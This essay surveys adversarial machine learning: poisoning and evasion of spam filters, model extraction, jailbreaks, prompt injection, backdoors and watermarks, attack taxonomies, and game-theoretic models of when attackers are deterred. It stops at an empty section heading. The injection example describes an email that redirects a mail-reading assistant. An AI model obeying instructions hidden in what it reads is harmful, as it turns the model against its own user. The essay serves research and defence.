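# The arms race between attackers and designers of machine learning systems, and whether security can become central to machine learning research

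## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A machine learning system derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many such systems do work that someone wants to undermine. The classic example is an email spam filter that learns from messages people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. The filter estimates how strongly each word indicates spam or legitimate mail, then combines the estimates for the words in a new message to classify it.

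In an *arms race*, an attacker and a designer repeatedly change their methods in response to each other. The *attacker* gains when a learning system fails, and the *designer* builds and maintains the system. In spam filtering, the attacker is a spammer who rewords messages when the filter blocks them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes the two usual tricks, which are misspelling the words that give spam away and adding words common in legitimate mail. The designer then collects the reworded messages and retrains the filter, and the spammer rewords them again.

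Rewording is a form of *evasion*, which means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A spammer can also use *poisoning*, which means tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Any sender can try this on a filter that retrains on incoming mail. Nelson (2010), in a doctoral thesis at Berkeley titled *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a widely known open-source filter. His attack messages contained huge numbers of ordinary words, and the filter trained on them as spam, so it learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With control of 1 percent of the training mail (about a hundred messages in ten thousand), a theoretically optimal attack made the filter misjudge more than 95 percent of legitimate messages. A more realistic version, with a vocabulary taken from the Usenet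 discussion network, made it misjudge 19 percent, still enough to make people switch a filter off. Nelson also built a defence that measures each new message's effect on a test filter and discards messages that do undue harm. It removed every variant of this attack that he tested, but it required extra computing and slightly reduced accuracy on legitimate mail.

*Model extraction* is copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. Papernot (2018) explains in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that a local copy lets an attacker search for weaknesses in private. Inputs that fool the copy will often fool the original too, because different models share many of their errors.

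Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to requests in ordinary words, made two more attacks possible. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its designer has forbidden. For example, a spammer might coax a chatbot into drafting a fraudulent letter despite its *guardrails* (rules, filters or trained refusals meant to stop such requests). In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and so makes the model act against its user's interests. If the spammer's target has an assistant program that reads mail and can send replies, the spammer doesn't need to fool the person as long as a message can redirect the assistant.

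How much any of this matters depends on who is attacking and with what. A *threat model* states what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Biggio and Roli distinguish three levels of knowledge. At the highest, the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the model's internal settings. At the middle level, the attacker knows roughly what kind of model it is and must train a substitute on similar data. At the lowest, the attacker can only query the model and see its answers, a setting often called "zero knowledge". Biggio and Roli think the name is an exaggeration, since anyone attacking a malware detector knows at least that it inspects programs and has some idea which changes to a program might affect the result.

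The attacker's costs are the part of a threat model most easily left out. Papernot observes that early work on evasion counted them and that most later work did not, probably because it dealt with images, which anyone can alter instantly and at will. Spammers, however, do have costs. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that a garbled advertisement sells less, which limits how much disguise is worth applying.

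### Why an accurate model can be an insecure one

Ordinary training picks, from a family of candidate rules, the one that does best on the examples at hand. Barreno and colleagues write the procedure as

f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is a message, y its true class, and ℓ the penalty when the rule's answer f(x) is wrong. The sum runs over the training examples. The last term, ρ weighted by λ, penalises complicated rules so that the model does not just memorise its examples. The formula does not include future mail, so applying the rule to it depends on *stationarity*, the assumption that training data and later data come from the same source with the same statistical make-up. This is close enough to true for many tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, but spammers change their messages in response to filters. Barreno and colleagues call the broken assumption "the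 crux of the secure learning problem".

The usual way of grading models rests on the same assumption. *Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (McDaniel, Papernot and Celik, 2016) distinguishes accuracy, which measures average performance, from security evaluation, which concerns the worst case. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies one message in a thousand. Its average performance is excellent, but a spammer who finds one wording it misses can send that message a million times, and the filter will then be wrong about nearly all of his mail.

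McDaniel and colleagues also explain geometrically where such wordings come from. They treat every possible message as a point on a plane, with a true line dividing spam from honest mail. Training produces an approximate line, and since no training set covers the whole plane, the two lines never quite coincide. Attackers want their messages to land in the strips between them. Finding a strip need not take any mathematics, since spammers, they write, already commonly tested variants against online filters before a campaign. McDaniel and colleagues wanted designers to measure how much an attacker must alter an input before the model changes its answer. That is one way to measure *robustness*, meaning how well a model keeps working when somebody chooses inputs to make it fail.

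In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues model the worst case as a game with a fixed order of moves. The designer chooses a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses a procedure for generating the test data, which may depend on whatever the attacker knows about the training data and the finished model. Both sides then add up their losses. The attacker selects the test data to cause trouble, whereas an ordinary accuracy score averages over data that nobody selected for that purpose.

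Making a model more robust to attack usually makes it perform worse in other conditions, though how much worse varies. Barreno and colleagues expect changes that harden a model against the worst case to make it less effective on average. Biggio and Roli illustrate the choice by plotting the accuracy of two models against the strength of an attack. One model is more accurate when nobody attacks, but the other loses accuracy more slowly as attacks grow stronger, so a designer who compared them only without attacks would pick the wrong one. Nelson studied a detector that learns normal network traffic in order to spot floods of hostile traffic. An attacker who added junk traffic during training, raising the average load by 10 percent, increased the share of missed floods from 3.67 percent to 28 percent, or to 38 percent if the attacker could see the whole network. A more robust statistical method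 roughly halved the miss rate under attack and did nearly as well as the original when nobody was attacking.

### Sorting the attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed classifying attacks by three properties. Later writers, including Biggio and Roli, extended this classification.

*Influence* concerns the attacker's reach. A causative attack alters the training data, and an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the model as it stands. *Security violation* concerns the damage. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as harmless, and an availability attack stops the system from doing its normal job, usually by making it reject legitimate input. *Specificity* concerns the aim, which runs from targeted (one message, one victim) to indiscriminate (any message that gets through). The properties vary independently, which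 gives eight classes. The 2010 paper illustrates all of them with spam:

| Influence and violation | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Mis-train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Mis-train it to pass any one of several |
| Causative, availability | Mis-train it to block a certain legitimate message | Mis-train it to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try many and keep whichever gets through |
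| Exploratory, availability | Forge a victim's return address so that replies swamp the inbox | Do the same to several inboxes |

In this scheme, evasion is exploratory and poisoning is causative. Model extraction is harder to classify, since the model being copied may still work perfectly. Biggio and Roli cover such attacks by adding privacy as another kind of violation. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are normally exploratory, because the attacker supplies an input and doesn't alter the training. But the scheme was developed around detectors that answer yes or no, and "false negative" only loosely describes a forbidden paragraph or a misdirected email.

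The bottom row of the table was nearly empty in practice. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks aimed at the learning component itself, and they suspected that anyone who only wants to disable a system has easier ways to do it. On this view, attackers choose the easiest method, which may not involve the model.

### Repair after the attack and repair before it

Biggio and Roli call the usual form of the arms race *reactive*. The attacker studies the defence and devises an attack against it, then the designer studies that attack and devises a countermeasure, which the attacker studies in turn.

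The argument's worked example is image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, where filters that analysed words could not detect it. They sent large volumes of image spam in 2006 and 2007, and designers responded with digital fingerprints of known spam pictures and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, much like the noise websites use in CAPTCHA puzzles to keep spammers' programs out. Designers trained new classifiers on visual features of the pictures. Image spam declined after that, but the arms race continued as spammers invented other tricks.

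Reactive defence always leaves a gap between the first attack and the repair. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning in computer security, cites measurements in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect the majority of the malicious programs in two collections. In the survey's own simulation with Android apps, a detector that watched for changes in the data and retrained itself did much better than one that did not, so long as the correct labels arrived at once. When the labels came one day late, the self-updating detector did worse than the other, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, fell to half. A day is long enough for many phishing attacks to change: 68 percent of the phishing emails that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

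In *proactive* defence, the designer identifies plausible threats, simulates the attacks, devises countermeasures where the damage justifies them, and repeats the process, all before releasing the system. This shortens the gap between attack and defence for attacks the designer anticipated. It doesn't directly help against others, so Biggio and Roli insist on starting with a careful threat model.

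Even a thorough designer has to release a system eventually, and the attacker then moves second. Papernot illustrates the advantage of moving second with two uses of hidden behaviour in models. An attacker can poison a model so that it carries a hidden behaviour, called a *backdoor*. An owner can use much the same technique to plant a *watermark*, a hidden behaviour used to recognise stolen copies. In 2018, removing such behaviour was often easier than inserting it so that it lasted. This gave the advantage to whoever moved second, which was the defender in the case of backdoors and the attacker in the case of watermarks.

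### Three claims and who makes them

From this material one can build an argument about what machine learning researchers ought to be doing. It has three parts:

- Financial incentives keep attackers coming.
- The contest has no natural end.
- Security must therefore become central to machine learning research.

People often run these together, but they come from different writers and have different scope.

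The claim about money has the clearest sources. Biggio and Roli say that a "flourishing underground economy" strongly motivates the spread of malware and similar threats, because it lets attackers easily turn a successful attack into cash. But they are describing computer crime in general, and only some of it involves fooling a learning system. *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field's open problems, is the closing chapter of a textbook whose introduction makes the narrower link. The introduction says that growing financial incentives attract more sophisticated criminals, and that attacking learning systems becomes lucrative where they are used to protect against crime. Whether this also applies beyond filters and detectors, for instance to a model that sorts photographs, is a separate question. Incentives can also work in the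 designer's favour. Papernot, drawing on the computer scientist Butler Lampson, says that no real-world lock is perfect, and that practical security consists of making attacks expensive enough while weighing the cost of protection against the cost of recovery. Attackers do not try when an attack costs more than it is expected to return. In this state, called *deterrence*, money would stop the race.

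Ceschin and colleagues state most clearly that the arms race will not end. Under the heading "The arms race will always exist", they say that both sides must keep investing to overcome each other. They argue that a trained model is a flexible kind of signature, which can recognise variations on what it has seen but cannot flag a threat whose telling feature it has no way to represent. They are writing about machine learning as a tool of computer security, where new malware arrives daily, and their claim does not necessarily apply to every use of machine learning. Nelson predicts in the closing chapter of his thesis that developing defences "will inevitably create an arms race", but he does not say that the race can never finish. He draws the practical lesson that a good defence must anticipate the counterattack.

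Papernot leaves open whether machine learning is "necessarily subject to the arms race" found elsewhere in computer security, and he gives reasons why it might differ. Combining several models can improve security, whereas mixing several operating systems in one network tends to add complexity and hence weaknesses. Much of machine learning can also be expressed mathematically, and cryptography advanced quickly once its practitioners had formally defined the attacker's goals and powers. Privacy research already has such a formal approach in *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that a model's behaviour would be almost the same whether or not any one person's data had been in the training set, whatever the attacker knows or tries. Papernot hopes for a comparable guarantee for security, with proof in place of testing, though he concedes that nobody can yet say precisely how performance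 in training relates to performance in use. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier says that defences for machine learning tend to be broken soon after publication, but that the same was true of cryptography in the 1990s, before that science settled down.

The third claim, that security should be central to machine learning research, is the hardest to attribute to any source. Joseph and colleagues call security analysis "a critical task for machine learning researchers and practitioners alike". McDaniel and colleagues want the field to revisit its measures of quality and to weigh resistance to attack together with results. Nelson's closing chapter asks designers to promote the security of their algorithms "in addition to other traditional metrics of performance". *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on an expert workshop,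 criticizes a fixation on small gains in performance scores and recommends making security research an important funding priority. By some counts, such research made up less than 1 percent of the field's papers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) addresses the balance between attack and defence within security research. All of these would give security more weight, but none of these passages goes as far as making it central.

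The existence of permanent, paid attackers justifies making security central to machine learning research only if the damage they do is large and research would reduce it more than ordinary maintenance does. An endless contest could still be manageable, with specialist firms absorbing the running cost while researchers work on other things. If the contest were winnable, a concentrated research effort might be worth more, because it would be needed only once.

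Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Mathematical models can show at what prices a calculating attacker persists or gives up, how much defence is worth buying, and sometimes whether a complete defence is possible, but they cannot supply the real prices. Controlled tests bear mainly on whether the race is endless. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or of target tasks on which an attack achieves its goal. The results are most informative when the attack is *adaptive*, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, because a static test only replays old attacks. A long run of broken defences would make an endless race more plausible but would not prove it. Tests also show how much research could improve security, though testers' motives reveal little about those of criminals.

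Measurements of criminal markets give the most direct evidence about money, including what attackers earn, what they pay, and whether better defences ever make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Persistent trade would also help show whether the arms race is endless, and the size of the losses would help show how much priority security deserves. Recorded attacks on deployed systems show what attackers attempt, sometimes why, whether new attacks follow repairs, and how much harm results, but only for cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. Surveys of organisations can show whether the people running models report profit-seeking attackers, recurring attacks and unmet needs, but a respondent may not know about an attack that worked. Counts of research papers can show how central security already is and whether the effort keeps growing as new attacks appear. They don't measure attackers'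 earnings, and a small share of papers doesn't by itself show that security gets too little attention.

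## Models of attackers and defenders who weigh costs

Whether attackers keep attacking for money depends partly on how they respond when attacks become more expensive. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, is one way to work this out. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) applied it to spam in *Adversarial Classification*. They saw spammers and filter designers as caught in a "never-ending game" and wanted to automate part of the designers' work.

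### A filter that expects a disguise

One model has two players, a spammer and the designer of a spam filter. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through, and loses some for every feature he changes, such as a word he adds. The designer gains from correct classifications and loses from mistakes, losing far more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. Each player maximises expected payoff, so the spammer leaves a message unchanged when he would lose more by disguising it than he would gain from its delivery.

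The filter adds up the evidence from each word into a score and blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold. A spammer whose message is over the threshold has to solve a shopping problem:

minimise the total price of the changes, subject to total reduction in score ≥ gap

The gap is the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. The attacker finds the lowest-cost changes that would close this gap, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth to him.

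The designer can do the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message x′, the improved filter works out which original spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message just under the threshold therefore looks suspicious if removing one innocent word would push it back over.

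Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each delivered message and lost one for each word he added, so adding more than about 20 words wasn't worthwhile. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when they were undisguised and all 481 when the spammer added words. An improved filter that anticipated his changes missed 93. When the spammer had to swap words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one 164. The disguise even helped the designer slightly, because a rational spammer rarely sends undisguised spam and the improved filter could therefore pass legitimate messages that resembled it.

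These results assume that both players know all of each other's costs and payoffs, that the spammer also knows the ordinary filter's internal settings, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. The designer assumes that the spammer picks the lowest-cost disguise, and the spammer assumes that the designer has not anticipated him. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could usually make a rough guess. The figure of 93 also comes from a single exchange in which the spammer is one step behind.

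They then repeated the exchange, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest decisions but still modelling it as an ordinary filter. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its method alone. The designer's payoff alternated between two levels. When the spammer added innocent words, the filter learned from the resulting spam to stop treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped the words, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The improved filter beat the ordinary one in every round. So this race neither ends nor escalates, and a designer who keeps playing gets a fairly steady benefit.

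Most later research still modeled a contest between attacker and defender but simplified the costs. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik (2023) explains that the usual model lets an attacker change an input by up to a fixed amount. Researchers chose such limits largely by convention, and widely recognize that they miss real constraints, such as the need for disguised malware to keep working. Such a model also can't show when an attacker would give up, because it assigns no cost to changes within the limit.

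### Defenders who only react

The designer in Dalvi's model has to know what the attacker wants and what disguises cost. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a defender who knows neither and waits to be attacked. They wrote about the security budget of a whole organisation, but their reasoning also applies to a team that maintains a filter.

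The model represents a computer system as a network of steps. An attacker might first break into a web server, for example, and then move to a database of credit card numbers. He gets some reward for each place he reaches. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use. The effect is weaker for a step with a large *attack surface*, which is harder to defend because it offers more ways in.

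In every round the defender commits to a division of the budget. The attacker sees it and picks a route, and afterwards the defender learns which route he took. The reactive strategy gives each step a share of the budget in proportion to

(1/β)^(n/w)

where n is the number of past attacks that used the step, w is its attack surface, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Steps that nobody has attacked get nothing. The defender moves β closer to 1 over time, so that each new attack shifts the budget less. This is the difference between the strategy and chasing the latest bug, which Barth and colleagues agree is probably ineffective.

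They compare it with the best fixed division of the same budget, chosen by somebody with complete knowledge of the system. Over T attacks on a system with E steps, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds his average profit against the fixed defence by at most

B √(ln E / 2T) + B (ln E + k) / T

where k is the average of 1/w over the steps. Suppose there are 100 steps, each with an attack surface of 1. After 100 attacks the reactive defender's disadvantage is at most 21 percent of the budget per attack, and after 1,000 attacks it is about 5 percent. The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, including irrational ones, and Barth and colleagues extend it to several uncoordinated attackers.

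A defender who reacts to attacks can even do better than one who plans ahead. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets and only one contains anything valuable. A defender who plans ahead without knowing which one must spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker ten times the return on his spending that he would get against a defender who knew. A reactive defender learns which target matters from where the attacks go. Similarly, a software company that discovers five equally severe flaws may do better to concentrate on the one that attackers are using.

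The result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can reallocate the budget without penalty, and the defender sees each attack before the next round. Spam filtering meets the first condition well because one missed advertisement does little harm, but an assistant program with access to a company's bank account may not. The third condition would not hold in Ceschin and colleagues' simulation, where labels arrive a day late.

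If the defence budget is too small, the attacker makes money even against the best fixed defence, and against one that is nearly as good. Still, the theorem removes one reason for thinking that the side that moves second in an arms race must lose. If a firm can survive individual attacks and observe them quickly, disciplined maintenance may protect it about as well as a fixed plan made with perfect foresight.

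### The discovery race

The attacker in Barth's model attacks in every round, however poor the return. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, let the attacker choose not to attack. Their model is a *Stackelberg* game, in which one side, here the designer, commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment.

In the game, an attacker and a designer both look for one flaw in an AI system. The designer finds and removes it at rate m. If m is 0.1 per day, this takes ten days on average. If the attacker finds the flaw first, he exploits it and gains v per day until the designer repairs the damage. Repair happens at rate u. The attacker chooses an amount of effort a, pays c per unit in advance, and finds the flaw at rate r per unit of effort.

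Both waiting times are random, with a constant chance of discovery from one moment to the next. In such a race the attacker's chance of finishing first is his share of the combined rate, ra / (ra + m). A successful compromise lasts 1/u days on average. His expected profit is therefore

profit = (v/u) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

The extra profit from a little more effort is the derivative of this with respect to a:

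vrm / [u (ra + m)²] − c

This falls as a rises, because each additional unit of effort improves the attacker's chances by less. If it is already zero or negative at a = 0, he does best to make no effort. Setting a = 0 turns the expression into vr/(mu) − c, so the attacker stays away when

mu ≥ vr/c

Otherwise he increases his effort until the extra profit reaches zero, which happens when ra + m = √(vrm/(uc)). Putting that into the formula for his chance of finishing first gives

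chance of compromise = 1 − √( mu / (vr/c) )

Suppose the flaw is worth v = $2,000 a day to the attacker, r is 0.02 per day, and effort costs c = $100 a unit. The designer finds flaws at a rate of mu = 0.1 per day and takes a day on average to repair a compromise. The deterrence threshold vr/c is 2,000 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.4, which is higher than mu. The attacker therefore buys 5 units of effort for $500. This gives him a 50 percent chance of a compromise worth $2,000 on average, so his expected gain is $1,000 and his expected profit is $500.

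| Situation | m | u | c | Threshold vr/c | mu | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | $100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Discovery twice as fast | 0.2 | 1 | $100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 29% |
| Repair twice as fast | 0.1 | 2 | $100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 29% |
| Both twice as fast | 0.2 | 2 | $100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Both twice as fast, cheaper attacks | 0.2 | 2 | $10 | 4 | 0.4 | 21.6 | 68% |

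Doubling both defensive rates brings mu to the threshold. The attacker's first bit of effort would then earn him no more than the $100 a unit it costs, so he doesn't start. If the price of effort then falls to $10, the threshold rises to 4 and he attacks again, with better odds than he had before the designer's improvements. To deter him again, the designer would have to raise the product of the two rates another tenfold.

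In this model, money keeps attackers coming only while vr/c exceeds mu. The threshold moves when attacks become cheaper or more productive, or when what the attacker can reach becomes more valuable. How much attack costs have actually changed has to be measured, and the model can only translate those measurements into pressure on the designer.

As defences improve, the attacker's effort can rise before it falls. Suppose u is 1, c is $100, and the designer raises m from 0.025 to 0.1, then to 0.225, then to 0.4. The attacker's effort goes from 3.75 units up to 5, back down to 3.75, and then to zero. At first he works harder to offset the better defences, but his chance of success falls throughout, from 75 percent to 50, 25 and then zero.

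In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) found the same rise and fall in a different model, adapted from a Cold War analysis from about 1951 at the RAND Corporation. Each unit of attacking effort has an independent chance s of getting through. As s falls, a rational attacker's effort first rises, in a phase Ebel and Mitra call "a classic arms race". His effort peaks at 1/e (about 37 percent) of the most that the prize could justify, then declines. He gives up entirely once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), where G is the value of the prize and c is the cost of a unit of effort. When the prize is large compared with the cost, this is roughly the point at which spending the whole value of the prize would produce one expected success.

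If attacks increase after defences improve, the race may be endless, or it may be heading towards deterrence. Researchers cannot tell which from the number of attacks alone. They also need some idea of what the attackers are earning.

### What deterrence costs the designer

Ebel and Mitra use the term "Price of Deterrence" for the spending needed to make the attacker give up. In their model, the defender's best choice may be to spend that much, to spend less for partial protection, or to spend nothing, depending on how vulnerable the system is at the start and what each side stands to lose or gain.

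The discovery race gives an exact condition. Suppose the repair rate u is fixed and the designer starts with a discovery rate m₀ too low to deter the attacker. Raising m by one unit costs κ by the cheapest available method, which might be automated testing or human testers. Each day of compromise costs the designer L. The designer chooses m to minimise

κ (m − m₀) + (L/u) × (chance of compromise)

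Every increase in m reduces the expected loss by less than the previous one did. Just before the attacker gives up, a further increase is worth Lc/(2vr) per unit. Paying for full deterrence is therefore rational only when

κ ≤ Lc / (2vr)

Say the designer in the example loses $10,000 per day of compromise. The right-hand side is then $12,500. Deterrence with u = 1 requires m = 0.4, an increase of 0.3, so the most it could rationally cost is $3,750, against an expected loss of $5,000 from doing nothing. (Both sums are for a single flaw, since Majumdar and Chavan charge the designer's costs per opportunity.)

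If κ were $15,000, deterrence would cost $4,500, still less than the $5,000 loss. But the designer would do better to stop at m = 0.28, which costs about $2,670 and leaves a 17 percent chance of compromise. The expected loss is then about $1,670, for a total of roughly $4,330. If κ were above $25,000, the designer would buy no extra discovery.

Economists' standard model of security spending, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, does not include an attacker who responds to defenses. Under its assumptions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, about 37 percent, of the loss it expects. In the discovery race, a designer who barely finds deterrence worthwhile spends 75 percent, because the last dollars both improve the odds against the attacker and remove his reason to try. In that case, a designer who treats attacks as a fixed hazard will spend too little.

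Cheaper attacks also change what the designer is willing to buy. When κ is $10,000 and attacking effort costs $100 a unit, deterrence is worth buying. If effort falls to $10 a unit, the limit on κ drops from $12,500 to $1,250. Deterrence would then cost $39,000, and even the first small improvement in discovery would be worth less than its price. A rational designer therefore buys no extra discovery and accepts an 84 percent chance of compromise. A fall in attack costs can thus bring the attacker back and lead the designer to give up on finding flaws first, even when both act rationally.

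Faster repair is often the better investment in that situation. Majumdar and Chavan compared designers who could spend on both discovery and repair with designers whose repair rate was fixed. At the lowest attack cost they tried, the flexible designer put all the extra money into repair. Expected compromise time fell from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and the designer's total cost, including losses, fell from 6.57 to 4.10. They also found a range in which cheaper repair shortens each compromise but leaves the chance of compromise unchanged, so a count of incidents would show no improvement. They chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

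In all these calculations, L covers only the designer's own losses. It includes harm to third parties, such as the people whose data an attacker steals, only if the designer has to compensate them. Leaving out the rest of that harm understates the value of deterrence to society.

### More flaws, less knowledge and other attackers

The discovery race's most optimistic assumption is that a system has only one flaw; real systems have more. Suppose the designer who had just achieved deterrence, with m = 0.2 and u = 2, faces ten such flaws and has to divide the same testing effort equally among them. If the attacker can search for each one separately, m falls to 0.02 per flaw and mu to 0.04. His chance of success on each flaw rises from zero to 68 percent, the same as after the tenfold fall in his costs. The rise would be smaller if repairs fixed many flaws at once or if testing could find any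 flaw equally well.

In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces 25 possible threats and an attacker who always uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack costs the attacker. The asset is worth $1 million, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must buy everything at the start buys 12 defences and suffers attacks in 2.4 percent of rounds. A defender who can add defences later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1 percent of rounds, but earns a 53 percent return on security spending, compared with 31 percent for the first defender. With much greater uncertainty, the first defender doesn't know which threats to defend against first, buys nothing, and suffers an attack in every round. The second starts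 with 7 defences and suffers attacks in about 16 percent of rounds.

A breach can therefore be part of a sensible policy, at least when breaches are as survivable as Barth and colleagues require. Böhme and Moore give the real example of payment cards in Britain. When banks there replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had foreseen the decline but underestimated how fast criminals would move to other kinds of fraud. Fixing one flaw reduced one kind of fraud, as the discovery race would predict, but it didn't deter the people committing it.

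*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models defenders with many entry points and attackers who can invest in weakening the defence itself. An attacker's spending on AI makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does, and it also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is worth more when there is more defence to weaken, so defensive spending can raise the attacker's return on investment, at least at first. If defences are hard to weaken, the attacker eventually stops investing in AI but can still attack by ordinary means. If they are easy to weaken, both sides keep spending heavily. Under Bono's assumptions, spending levels off wherever it starts, so the arms race stops escalating but remains expensive.

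If a defender must spread a fixed capacity for analysing warnings across ten entry points, with no sharing of information between them, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one. If warnings at one entry point fully inform detection at all the others, the number of entry points has no effect on that advantage. Even 10 percent sharing reduces the multiple from ten to about five. Bono takes the level of sharing as given and doesn't model its cost, which leaves open whether a defender could afford it.

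The models also differ in how much each side must know. Barth's defender doesn't need to know the attacker's rewards, but has no guarantee that attacks will stop. The discovery race provides that guarantee, but only if the designer knows v, r and c. A designer who sets mu at 0.4 because the flaw seems to be worth $2,000 a day has no margin for error. If the flaw is worth $4,000, the attacker returns with a 29 percent chance of success. The attacker must know how quickly the designer finds and repairs flaws. One who underestimates either speed may attack at a loss, but the victim is still compromised. Majumdar and Chavan name a repeated game with uncertain capabilities as a next step. Their present model has no later rounds in which either side could learn that it was wrong.

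Attackers also have different thresholds. A designer who keeps mu at 0.4 deters someone for whom vr/c is 0.3. Against the same defence, an attacker with the same skill and costs as the one in the example, but ten times as much to gain, has a 68 percent chance of success. For a state intelligence service or a person with a grudge, v may have little to do with money. Bono argues that an attacker with a very large payoff, such as a state attacking important infrastructure, will respond to good detection by switching to simpler and less powerful methods rather than giving up. That still helps the defender, but a designer who expects such attackers to give up may stop looking for them too early, when they have only changed methods.

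An attacker who leaves one target may move to another. Barth and colleagues imagine a discouraged attacker "attacking a different organization or starting a legitimate business", and only the second outcome spares other organizations. If attackers mostly move on, each firm's defences work partly by diverting attacks to other firms, and Bono argues that firms will then spend too much on their own defences. They will also spend too little on pooling warnings, because each firm bears the cost of contributing while all of them share the benefit. Bono bases this argument on general economic reasoning rather than on the formal model, which has only one defender.

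## Proofs about whether a defence can be completed

A contest between attackers and designers can end with flaws still in the system, if attackers give up because attacking is no longer worthwhile. It could also end because the designer has removed every flaw. Whether a designer can do this is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what counts as a failure and whether the designer may keep making repairs.

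### The incompleteness argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no finite, consistent set of rules can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, applies Gödel's reasoning to the guardrails of AI systems. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "guardrail" broadly to include the cleaning of training data, checks on the model, filters that run beside it and protections on the servers underneath. He represents all of them as a *checker*, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

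His argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
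3. Now write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
4. This program is short. The number n takes up about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program stays the same length whatever n is.

Suppose the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is a million. Writing down a million takes 20 bits, so the whole program has about 10,020 bits. It outputs a prompt only after the checker accepts a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can produce that prompt. Because the program is itself shorter than a million bits, any output would make the proven statement false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program searches forever without outputting a prompt. Infinitely many prompts cannot be produced by any program of a million bits or fewer, but the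 checker cannot confirm this for any of them.

The argument assumes only that the checker is a program of some fixed length. Adding guardrails makes the checker longer, but a larger n produces the same contradiction, so the argument covers any finite, fixed set of guardrails. Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Because the number of possible prompts is then finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but he points out that no organisation has the resources to test every string within the limit.

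The analogy with Gödel is sound for proof, since a fixed checker will always leave some truths unconfirmed, but it is much weaker as an account of jailbreaks. The unconfirmed truths concern the lengths of programs, whereas a guardrail has to classify prompts as forbidden or allowed. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the forbidden ones without proving anything about program length. The search in step 3 also presupposes some way of listing the forbidden prompts, which Vassilev defines as those the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". He then concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, which may well be true, but he asserts this without deriving it. He repeats this conclusion in NIST's June 2026 announcement of his paper.

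### Safe programs that no checker can clear

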